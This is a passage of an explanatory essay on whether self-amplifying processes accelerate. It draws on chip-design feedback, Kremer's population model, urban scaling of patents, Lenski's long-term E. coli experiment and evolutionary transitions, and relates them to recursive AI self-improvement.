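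Finally, the r of 5 for chips is an average over one period. Thorstad criticises Chalmers for inferring the proportionality thesis from Alan Turing's early success, because growth at one point on a curve is weak evidence of growth much further along. The same objection applies to chips, especially now that transistors are so small that the size of atoms limits further shrinking. The economy's r of 0.3 is similarly limited because it averages over everything from farming to haircuts.

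### Solomonoff's researchers on faster chips

Solomonoff's thought experiment, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, shows why these numbers matter. The researchers' speed first doubles after two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so their speed would become infinite after four years.

Solomonoff assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. With the β for chips, and with density treated as speed, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more thought than the last. The first three doublings then take 2 years, 1.15 years and 0.66 years, and speed becomes infinite after 4.7 years instead of four. With the whole economy's β, the second doubling takes more than 10 years and the third more than 55. The calculation leaves out the duplication parameter because the researchers get faster but their number stays the same.

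Manufacturing time slows the process much more than rising difficulty does. Suppose making the new chips takes half a year of each doubling, and faster thinking can't shorten it. With the β for chips, the first three doublings take 2, 1.36 and 0.99 years, and later ones approach six months each. Chip density would eventually grow exponentially at four times the rate of Moore's law, but it would no longer reach infinity in a finite time. In practice, building and equipping a new chip factory takes years, so the final pace might not be much faster than the old one. Solomonoff's researchers would do better to look for improvements that need no new factory, such as better software.

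The history of Moore's law already includes a weaker form of this feedback. Engineers have long used computers to design chips, yet research effort still rose 18-fold, so better tools did not offset the growing difficulty while people did most of the thinking. The feedback was weaker because doubling a computer's speed doesn't double how fast a human engineer thinks, as it would for Solomonoff's researchers.

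### Yudkowsky's objection from world output

In his 2017 essay, Chollet claimed that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep self-improving systems from growing exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky, in a reply published by MIRI, called this "refuted by a single glance at world GDP". World output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so people must have either expanded every necessary input or found a way to do without it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that scientific progress had recently looked linear, but he blamed human bureaucracy and didn't expect a unified AI system to have the same problem.

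Growing inputs can produce exponential growth even when returns diminish steeply, so the growth of world output is compatible with diminishing returns to improvement. It does refute the claim that no real system with bottlenecks can grow exponentially. The American economy sustained exponential growth in this way for decades. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, it has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. If that effort had stopped rising when total factor productivity was growing by 1.5 per cent a year, then with a β of 3.4, productivity growth would have fallen to half that rate after about 20 years and to a quarter after about 59.

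This also weakens the inference from steady economic growth to a k slightly above 1, the position Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. In Fermi's pile, k counted only neutrons that came from earlier neutrons. Much of the growth in research has come from population growth and from a larger share of people and money going into it. Better technology may have helped with both, but economic growth alone doesn't show how much.

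Reinvesting the proceeds of growth has a limited effect when the researchers are human. Suppose a country spends 3 per cent of its output on research. If new technology doubles output per person, the research budget doubles, but wages roughly double too, so the budget pays for about as many researchers as before. The country can raise the share it spends, but not beyond 100 per cent. AI researchers would change this, because better chips and software make them cheaper to run even as the economy grows. The same 3 per cent would then pay for more and more research, and growth could accelerate if r were above 1 and no other input held it back.

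## Populations and cities: whether more people produce ideas faster

The rise in wages that limits reinvestment in research is fairly new. For most of history, better technology barely raised the average person's income, because the extra food supported a larger population. Some of the additional people had new ideas, which helped feed still more people. This is the strongest historical case of a self-amplifying process that sped up over time.

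### More people, more ideas, more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model of this loop. The model starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If everybody has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and all its members can use them. Kremer assumes that each invention improves technology by a fixed proportion. Technology's growth rate is then g × p, where p is the number of people and g is how inventive each person is.

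He combines this with Thomas Malthus's account of population. Land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. Population rises when income is above the level at which births and deaths balance, and falls when income is below it. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income. How many more depends on s, the share of output that goes to the owners of land. If s is a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Population growth is then

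(dp/dt) / p = g p / s

so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. An animal population with limited food does the opposite and slows down as it grows.

In Jones's equation, this basic version sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas never get harder to find. When Kremer relaxes both assumptions, growth still accelerates as long as λ exceeds β × s. With s at a third, doubling technology multiplies the population by eight under Malthus's assumptions, and r only has to exceed a third, compared with 1 for AI software. A farming society could therefore accelerate even if ideas were getting harder to find quite quickly.

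Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from 1 million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990. Annual growth was below 0.00073 per cent from 200,000 to 10,000 BC. It averaged 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600, and about 2 per cent in the 1960s. The doubling time fell from roughly 95,000 years to 35. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and excluding the data from before 200 BC barely changes this relation.

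### Regions cut off by rising seas

Population and its growth rate might have risen together for some other reason, so Kremer also looked for societies that differed in size and could not exchange ideas. Modern countries don't meet the second condition, because even a small country like Belgium can use technology from anywhere. But when the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas almost completely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four started with similar tools and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have developed technology faster. The table compares population densities in 1500 with the model's predictions, using the value of g that Kremer chose to match the Old World.

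| | Land area, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Larger landmasses had more advanced technology in 1500. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

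If size made no difference, the four regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24. But anything else that comes with a large area would produce the same order. For example, the Old World had more wild plants and animals suited to farming, which Jared Diamond argues explains much of its lead. The model's prediction for the Americas is also too low by a factor of about six. The comparison is good evidence that technology did not advance at the same rate everywhere, but weaker evidence that the number of inventors was the reason.

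### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, with a jump to a faster rate between them. He fitted three modes to estimates of world output over two million years. In the hunting mode, output doubled every 224,000 years. The farming mode took over around 4900 BC, and output then doubled every 909 years. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition from farming was so gradual that actual output was still doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

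On this reading, a larger population doesn't speed up growth within a mode. Size matters, if at all, because a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain scale, density or level of technology. Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best smoothly accelerating curve, though his has more parameters to adjust. He also found that, using only data up to 1900, a four-mode version of his method would have predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he prefers, would have predicted 22-fold.

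If another jump were as large as the earlier ones, the world economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson admits that this sounds fantastic, and two or three jumps are very few to extrapolate from. Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that an endless series of such jumps would itself lead to a singularity. The two readings therefore differ mainly in whether growth speeds up smoothly or in steps.

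### Guesses about ancient populations

The early population figures may not be good enough to show whether more people produce ideas faster. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. He also suspects that Kremer exaggerates how much innovation contributed to early growth. For example, farmers could multiply by taking familiar crops to new land, and Kremer says his model leaves out settlement.

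Kremer repeated his test on three other sets of population estimates and found the same pattern, but the sets differ widely. For 4000 BC, his main source gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, the estimates run from 133 million to 300 million, a range wide enough to change whether growth sped up afterwards. With Kremer's preferred 170 million, the growth rate nearly doubled, from 0.037 per cent a year in the ten millennia before that date to 0.073 per cent in the sixteen centuries after it. With 300 million, it fell slightly, from 0.043 to 0.037 per cent.

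A long comment on Garfinkel's post replies that growth since 1500, for which the data are best, looks like continuous acceleration. It also says that discarding the figures between the years 1 and 1500 removes some of the best evidence against acceleration, since growth then was slower than a smooth curve would suggest. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit for continuous acceleration, which seems about right.

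Roodman criticises Kremer's statistics for adding random errors to a fixed curve, because a plague that delays one invention can alter everything that follows. His own model lets such shocks affect later growth. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, it still shows growth accelerating, but less strongly. An economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast, instead of ten times. The early output estimates still depend on guesses about population, so better statistics can't remove Garfinkel's objection.

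### When people stopped turning wealth into children

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the accelerating curve and predicted, apparently in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1 per cent a year. On Kremer's fitted line, a population of that size would be growing by more than 4 per cent a year.

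The trend broke in the 1960s. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the UN figures that Roodman quotes. Fertility fell even though food had not run out and the world was richer than it had ever been.

A fuller version of Kremer's model predicts this. Population can grow only so fast, so accelerating technological progress eventually outpaces it and income per person rises. In poor societies, higher income means more surviving children. Above a certain income, parents have fewer children as income rises, because their time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. Faster invention therefore eventually raises income enough that population growth begins to fall.

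Kremer's loop apparently ran for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating, although nobody had reached a limit to what could be invented. It broke because families spent their gains on something other than more children, so rising output no longer sped up population growth. Research kept growing only because governments and companies moved more people and money into it.

Even at its fastest, the loop was slow, because population took about 35 years to double and a newborn needs around two decades to become an inventor. A company that runs AI researchers could use its revenue to buy computers and run more researchers within months or a few years. It could also spend the money on something else, as families did.

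### Tool kits on islands and in the laboratory

Tasmanians did not just fall behind the mainland. As Kremer notes, they once made bone tools and then lost the ability. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in 2004. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount a, but copies vary, and occasionally somebody does better. With more learners, a lucky improvement is more likely. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

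−a + b (ln N + 0.58)

where N is the number of people learning from one another and b is how widely their attempts vary. If a is seven times b, a population above about 616 gains skill, and a smaller one loses it until the technique is simple enough to copy reliably. Henrich argued that a few thousand Tasmanians were too few to maintain their most difficult skills after the sea cut them off from the mainland.

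Population size enters this formula only as a logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 people adds exactly as much to each generation's gain as going from 1 million to 2 million. The model gives a reason to expect that complex technology requires a minimum population. But on the model's own scale of skill, the returns to adding people diminish steeply, unlike in Kremer's model, where twice as many people have twice as many ideas.

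Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 by counting the fishing and foraging tools of ten Pacific island societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Going by these two extremes, doubling the population would increase the number of kinds by about 24 per cent. However, a tool kit builds up over centuries, so its size doesn't directly measure how fast people invent.

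Experiments can vary group size while holding everything else fixed. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they copied and improved a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, made improvements more often, and were more likely to retain both skills. How people share ideas also matters. Derex and Boyd later found that partly connected groups developed more complex solutions than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work, because full contact led people to settle on the same approach too early.

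Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain the archaeological record. They pointed out that models like Henrich's assume that people learn from the most skilled person in a large group, whereas children in small societies often learn from their parents. In most comparisons of hunter-gatherers, tool complexity depended on the environment, not on population. Kline and Boyd's islanders mostly grew food, so their result might not apply to Tasmania's hunter-gatherers. Henrich and others disputed this reading. The experiments can't settle the argument, because they show that group size can matter in a short game, not that it caused the loss of bone tools.

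### What a larger city adds

Doubling the number of inventors might more than double the number of ideas. The economist Simon Kuznets thought that large populations allow closer intellectual contact and finer specialisation, and he cited the concentration of innovation in cities. Kremer's equations permit this. When he combined the historical pattern with modern growth of 2 per cent a year in technology and 1 per cent in population, he got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. A λ above 1 would mean that the output of ideas rises more than proportionally with the number of people. But the result depends on the population growth rate having been exactly proportional to population. With the milder acceleration that Roodman found, the same calculation gives a λ of only 0.66.

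Cities provide a more direct test because they have much better records than ancient islands. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) estimated scaling exponents for many quantities. A quantity's scaling exponent is the power of a city's population that best predicts that quantity. The table shows exponents from this study, as listed in *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008), and what each implies for a city with twice the population.

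| | Scaling exponent | In a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Private research employment | 1.34 | 2.53 times as much |
| New patents | 1.27 | 2.41 times as many |
| Research employment | 1.26 | 2.39 times as much |
| Inventors | 1.25 | 2.38 times as many |
| Economic output | 1.15 | 2.22 times as much |
| Road surface | 0.83 | 1.78 times as much |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 1.71 times as many |

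An exponent of 1.27 means that people in a city twice as large file about 21 per cent more patents each. Most of this increase comes from the larger city having more inventors per person, since patents per inventor rise by only about 1 per cent. In *Invention in the city*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky (2007) studied about 2.9 million patents from 331 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2001 and found that individual inventors were about equally productive in cities of all sizes. Networks of people who patented together did not explain the higher patenting rate in larger cities either.

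Patenting therefore rises more than proportionally with a city's population but roughly in proportion to its number of inventors, which corresponds to a λ of about 1. The country gains little if large cities draw their extra inventors from smaller places. It gains more if living in a large city turns people into inventors who would otherwise have done something else. Comparing cities at a single point in time can't distinguish these two effects. Enrico Moretti followed individual inventors as they moved between American cities and reported in 2021 that they patented more after joining a larger cluster in their own field, though the effect was small, at roughly 5 per cent for a cluster twice the size.

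The exponents also depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky used metropolitan areas, which each combine a core city with surrounding counties that share its labour market. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using population density and commuting. Most quantities grew in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used. Where the relation was not proportional, the exponent varied considerably with the boundary.

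The standard method fits a straight line to the logarithms of population and output. Cosma Shalizi argued in 2011 that such lines look impressive partly because any city total rises with population, and that population predicts output per person much less well. Jorge Leitão and colleagues tested several statistical models in 2016 and found that the evidence for an exponent different from 1 often depends on how the model treats random variation between cities. *Urban Scaling*, a 2026 review, reports that most analyses find weaker exponents than those in Bettencourt's 2013 theory.

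Able people also move to large cities, which raises output there even if living there doesn't make them more productive. In a 2019 study, Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues used Swedish population registers to separate this sorting from the effect of city life. Differences in who lived where accounted for about half of the superlinear scaling of wages. They studied wages rather than patents, but sorting could easily be as strong among inventors, since universities and research companies recruit nationally.

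Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky describe a virtuous cycle in which new knowledge draws creative people to a city, where they produce more knowledge. Economists have found that in many countries a city's growth rate depends little on its size, whereas a cycle strong enough to keep accelerating should make the largest cities grow fastest. High rents and long commutes probably offset much of the attraction of large cities.

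## Evolving bacteria: measured returns over tens of thousands of generations

Bacteria are much easier to study than human populations, whose ancient sizes are partly guesswork and whose histories cannot be rerun. Bacteria divide several times a day and survive freezing, so biologists can compare them directly with their ancestors. In 1988 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lenski began the longest such experiment, with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It is the best direct measurement of what continued selection achieves.

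### Competing against frozen ancestors

Each population lives in a flask with a little glucose as food. Every day, the laboratory moves 1 per cent of the liquid into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, put the total number of generations at over 75,000, which would take humans nearly two million years.

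Fitness is an organism's reproductive success relative to its competitors. To measure it, researchers thaw an ancestor and mix it with its descendants in equal amounts. A harmless genetic marker makes one form red colonies and the other white, so the researchers can count both before and after they compete for the same glucose. The descendants' fitness is their growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the descendants double 7.5 times in a day while the ancestor doubles five times, their fitness is 1.5.

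The descendants don't do better in every respect, however. *The stagnation paradox* notes that evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows in its own flask, partly because the evolved cells are larger.

### Slowing gains with no visible ceiling

Biologists long expected fitness to level off under constant conditions. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, called such a plateau the most consistent result of more than two decades of experimental evolution. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. One curve approaches a ceiling. The other, a power law, keeps slowing down but never levels off. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted equations, where w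 is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

With a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950

The first curve never rises above 1.7007. On the second, each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.24. The table shows the two equations' predictions at three dates. The last column gives the average gain since the row above or, for the first row, since the start.

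| Generation | Fitness with a ceiling | Fitness under the power law | Power-law gain per 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.073 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 0.0073 |
| 500,000 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 0.0009 |

The last row is an extrapolation that would take about two centuries to check. Even at generation 50,000 the curves are only 3 per cent apart, so choosing between them takes very precise measurements. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 of nine of the twelve populations. The other three had changed in ways that made the standard test unusable. From generation 40,000 to 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3 per cent and the power law predicted 3.9 per cent. The actual gain was 5.1 per cent, and all nine populations improved in both halves of the period.

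The power law therefore predicted the new data much better and, if anything, underestimated the fitness gains. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* repeated the comparison with another measure of fitness per generation, and the power law again fitted better. Wiser (2015) found the same pattern in Avida, a computer world in which self-copying programs mutate and compete.

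These results reject one particular curve with a ceiling, but they don't prove that fitness has no limit. A curve that approached a higher ceiling more slowly might fit as well as the power law does. Still, the power law's predictions remain physically plausible for a long time. Lenski and colleagues note that even after millions of generations, it implies growth rates that some bacteria already reach in ideal conditions.

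### Why the same mutation helps less later

Selection might use up the best mutations first, like the easiest fish to catch in Thorstad's pond. Mutations also change one another's effects, which geneticists call epistasis. In *diminishing-returns epistasis*, a helpful mutation helps less in an organism that is already fitter.

In *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011) tested for this in *Methylobacterium*, a bacterium that can live on methanol. They replaced the enzymes it uses to process formaldehyde with another species' version, which cut its growth rate on methanol to a third of normal. The altered bacteria then evolved for 600 generations, and their fitness rose by 67 per cent on average. The team took four genetic changes, one of them a bundle of six mutations, from one very fit descendant and built bacteria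 with all 16 possible combinations. Every change helped in every combination, but three of the four helped less in bacteria that were already fitter.

The three changes seem to have reduced the same loss of fitness. The bacteria made too much of the foreign enzymes, which lowered their fitness by about 14 percentage points. A mutation that halves this loss restores seven points, but a second mutation that halves the remainder restores only 3.5. A model in which the changes reduce a shared loss explained 97 per cent of the variation in fitness among the combinations, compared with 64 per cent for a model in which each change multiplies fitness by a fixed amount.

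In *Negative epistasis between beneficial mutations in an evolving bacterial population* (2011), Khan, Dinh and colleagues studied the first five mutations to take over one of Lenski's populations. Four showed diminishing returns, helping less in fitter bacteria, while the fifth helped more. The review *Epistasis and evolution* (2023) describes similar slowdowns in yeast and in viruses that infect bacteria, and reports that the least fit of several related strains usually adapts fastest.

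Couce and colleagues studied how the supply of helpful mutations changed as *E. coli* evolved. They inserted pieces of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria, usually disabling a gene, and measured each insertion's effect on fitness. In the ancestors, 0.9 per cent of insertions raised fitness by more than 3 per cent. After 50,000 generations, 0.5 per cent did. The share of harmful insertions hardly changed.

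The supply of helpful mutations fell by less than half, yet according to the fitted power law, fitness was rising about 150 times more slowly at generation 50,000 than at the start. The smaller supply can't explain all of that slowdown, so the remaining helpful mutations must also have helped less, unless most of the change was in subtler mutations that such insertions can't imitate. Couce and colleagues also found that the set of helpful mutations kept changing, as some that had been useless or harmful in the ancestor became helpful and others stopped helping. The stock of possible improvements was therefore not fixed, which may be one reason the gains have continued for so long.

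### A new food after 31,000 generations

The populations differed widely, although their average fitness rose smoothly. One population, Ara+1, was the least fit of the nine at generation 40,000. Diminishing returns should have left it the most room to improve, but it gained only 2.5 per cent over the next 20,000 generations, the smallest gain of the nine. Lenski and colleagues suggest that its evolutionary path may have left it with fewer useful mutations available. It had an unusual number of mutations caused by a piece of DNA that copies itself into new places, and these tend to disrupt genes in ways that later mutations can't easily correct.

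After about 31,000 generations, another population began to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. The flasks had always contained citrate to keep iron available, so the population gained a second source of food and its numbers rose. No other population has evolved this ability.

In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reran this population's evolution from frozen samples to test whether it had just been lucky. They found no new citrate users among trillions of cells from the ancestor and from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability, so at least one earlier mutation must have made it easier to evolve. The group later traced the decisive step to a duplicated stretch of DNA, which put a citrate-transporting gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The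 first citrate users grew poorly on citrate until further mutations improved them.

The wait also depended on the selection conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and two colleagues reported that *E. coli* could evolve citrate use within 100 generations when they selected for it directly. Citrate use was therefore hard to evolve while glucose was the main food, but not intrinsically rare.

The power-law data exclude this population from the time it began using citrate, because the usual competition no longer measures its fitness meaningfully. The fitted curve therefore describes gradual improvement at using glucose and omits the largest single change in the experiment.

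### Whether evolution got better at evolving

Most of these gains made the bacteria better at competing for food. For the process to amplify itself, selection would also have to make them better at producing useful mutations. The simplest way is to mutate more often. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, six of the twelve populations developed mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's after losing part of their ability to prevent or repair errors in their DNA.

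Three of these six were among the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues compared, and they were the three fittest at every date. But they can't have led the others by much more than 10 per cent on average, because all nine were too similar in fitness. Under the fitted power law, searching 100 times faster from the start would raise fitness by about 55 per cent. The three became hypermutable only after the experiment had begun, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference between 10 and 55 per cent.

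Part of the extra supply of mutations is wasted because these bacteria don't recombine sexually. Two helpful mutations that arise in different cells can't combine in one descendant, so the two lineages compete and one of the mutations is usually lost. This resembles the duplicated work that keeps λ below 1 in research. Extra mutations also do damage because, as *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018) points out, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. Most of the hypermutable lineages later evolved lower mutation rates.

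A gene that raises the mutation rate can also spread without being useful itself, because it shares a cell with a helpful mutation, as *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* (2025) notes. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, provide better evidence that selection can favour the capacity to evolve. They revived four types of bacteria from one of Lenski's populations. The two types that eventually took over had at first been less fit than the two that died out. Repeating the evolution many times from each type suggested that the eventual winners had more potential to improve.

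In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) rewarded this capacity directly. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with one form that builds a floating mat and another that doesn't. Each lineage had to switch from one form to the other by mutation, then back again, with three or six days for each switch. If a lineage failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful one. They ran four groups of eight lineages and followed the most successful group through 80 switches.

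In that group, one gene eventually accounted for most of the switches. It gained a seven-letter DNA sequence that the cell's copying machinery sometimes repeated or skipped, which turned the gene off or on. Each extra copy of the sequence made further slips more likely, and with six copies the gene mutated more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. The rest of the genome mutated at the normal rate. Once lineages began to switch this way, they failed in 10 per cent of attempts, down from 26 per cent. In two of the other groups, the mutation rate rose 300- to 350-fold across the whole genome, and the fourth group died out.

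The repeated sequence could have started a self-amplifying process, since more copies led to more slips, which could add more copies. But every lineage that gained extra copies in the main experiment later went back to one, because three to six days were usually enough to switch without them. Extra copies built up only when Barnett and colleagues made conditions favor faster switching, by using smaller populations and allowing only a day per switch. The surviving lineages then had eight extra copies on average after ten switches.

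The repeats also had an unexpected benefit. Of the lineages that left the mat-building form through the repeats, 21 per cent picked up an additional mutation at the same time, compared with 6 per cent of those that switched in other ways. Some of these mutations were helpful in their own right, probably because lineages that switched early had more time left to improve in other ways. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) calls the study the first experimental evidence that natural selection can shape genetic systems to improve future evolution. However, the bacteria only got better at returning to two forms they had already evolved many times. Barnett and colleagues call the experimental regime "contrived", but think disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions when they repeatedly have to evade an immune system.

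### Selection without reinvestment

In Lenski's experiment, greater fitness doesn't enlarge the search for further improvements, because the glucose supply limits how many cells can grow each day and the daily dilution fixes the number of generations. This corresponds to constant research effort in Jones's equation. The fitted power law then gives a β of about 10.5 (1/0.095), compared with 7.2 for corn yields and 0.2 for computer chips. At that β, a 10 per cent rise in fitness cuts the rate of further proportional improvement by nearly two-thirds. Even if the search grew in proportion to fitness, progress would speed up only if λ were above 10.5, and the hypermutable populations suggest that it is below 1.

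The value of β depends on the scale, as it does for chess and IQ. If the ancestor doubles five times in a day, bacteria with a fitness of 1.7 double 8.5 times and leave about 11 times as many descendants. If we measure progress by the ratio of descendants instead of the ratio of growth rates, β at generation 50,000 is about 1.6, so improvement still slows, but much less steeply.

Neither scale measures intelligence. Fitness in these flasks is success at one task under conditions that Lenski's laboratory keeps constant, and improving it can weaken other abilities. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility* found that the evolved bacteria tended to become more vulnerable to antibiotics, apparently as a side effect of helpful mutations. In nature, the environment and competing species change, which can create new opportunities for improvement or make old gains useless.

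Engineers can spend years on a tool that will only be useful later, but natural selection also doesn't favour a mutation for what it will make possible in future. The mutations that helped make citrate use possible had to survive for other reasons, or by luck. The eventual winners that Woods and colleagues studied were at first less fit than their rivals, and they survived only because further helpful mutations arose before those rivals had displaced them.

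## The history of life: long pauses and rare transitions

Lenski's experiment has run for less than forty years. The same blind process of mutation and selection took about four billion years to produce people, and for most of that time nothing on Earth had a brain. Either intelligence is hard to evolve, or something else delayed it.

The table uses dates for life, complex cells and humans collected by Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. The oxygen dates come from Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, and the approximate date for animals comes from Watson (2025), *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Complex cells, or eukaryotes, keep their DNA in a nucleus and make up all animals, plants and fungi.

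| | Billion years ago | Share of Earth's history already over |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 4.1–3.5 | 10–23% |
| Lasting oxygen in the air | 2.4–2.2 | 47–52% |
| Complex cells | 1.9–1.6 | 58–65% |
| Large animals | about 0.6 | 87% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.0002 | 99.996% |

Whether evolution seems to speed up depends on which events are counted. The gaps between the origins of life, complex cells, animals and people are roughly 2, 1 and 0.6 billion years, which suggests acceleration. Mills and colleagues also include the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. Their five events are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest, which looks more like a steady pace. Both lists leave out everything that didn't lead to people, so neither is a fair sample of what evolution produced.

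### Transitions that changed evolution itself

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that life became complex through eight major transitions, which changed how organisms store and pass on information. In many of them, things that had reproduced independently could reproduce afterwards only as parts of a larger whole. For example, mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live alone.

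Some of these transitions mainly produced a new kind of organism, such as multicellular animals. Others changed how evolution searches. Chromosomes linked genes so that cells copied them as a set. DNA and the genetic code gave organisms a more reliable store of information. Sex mixed the genes of different parents, and language let people pass on discoveries without waiting for a mutation.

Biologists have since revised the list of transitions. Mills and colleagues report that a newer definition counts a transition only if it produces a new kind of individual that selection can act on, which excludes language. They also warn against treating the transitions as steps towards intelligence, since the newer list includes naked mole-rat colonies.

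Oxygen-producing photosynthesis was not on the list, but its output fed back into later evolution over hundreds of millions of years. Bacteria that used sunlight to split water released oxygen as waste, and complex cells and animals came to depend on it. Watson estimates that about half a billion years passed between the first such bacteria and lasting oxygen in the air, because the Earth's surface had to oxidise first.

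### How sex speeds up the search

Sex can combine helpful mutations that arise in different cells. Lenski's bacteria reproduce asexually, so they lose many of these mutations. Suppose that in a population of a million yeast cells, 100,000 carry one helpful mutation and a different 100,000 carry another, on a different chromosome. If each mutation occurs once in ten million cell divisions, the population would need about 50 generations of asexual reproduction to produce a single cell with both. One round of random mating would produce about 5,000 such cells.

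In 2016, Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai compared sexual and asexual reproduction in yeast, which can reproduce either way. They let sexual and asexual populations evolve for about 1,000 generations and sequenced their DNA to track mutations. The sexual populations adapted faster. In the asexual ones, helpful mutations competed with one another, and seriously harmful mutations spread when they occurred in the same cell as a helpful one. Mating broke up these combinations, so selection could keep the helpful mutations and remove the harmful ones.

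Gray and Goddard (2012) had reached a similar explanation in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, using yeast populations that differed only in whether they could mate. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments, adds that populations with plenty of existing variation adapt mainly by using it, before new mutations contribute much, and that sex makes this more efficient.

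In the terms used earlier for research, sex reduces the waste that keeps λ low. But adapting faster doesn't necessarily make a population better at recombining its genes, so a faster search need not lead to an even faster one. The fossil record shows no sign of a runaway either. Red algae were already reproducing sexually 1.2 billion years ago, and large animals appeared only about 600 million years later.

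### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligent life took about half of the Sun's stable lifetime to appear on Earth. He saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so he expected the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be either far shorter or far longer than that lifetime. If it were far shorter, people should have appeared when Earth was much younger. Carter concluded that it is far longer, in which case most stars burn out before intelligence appears, and observers live only on the few planets where it evolved in time.

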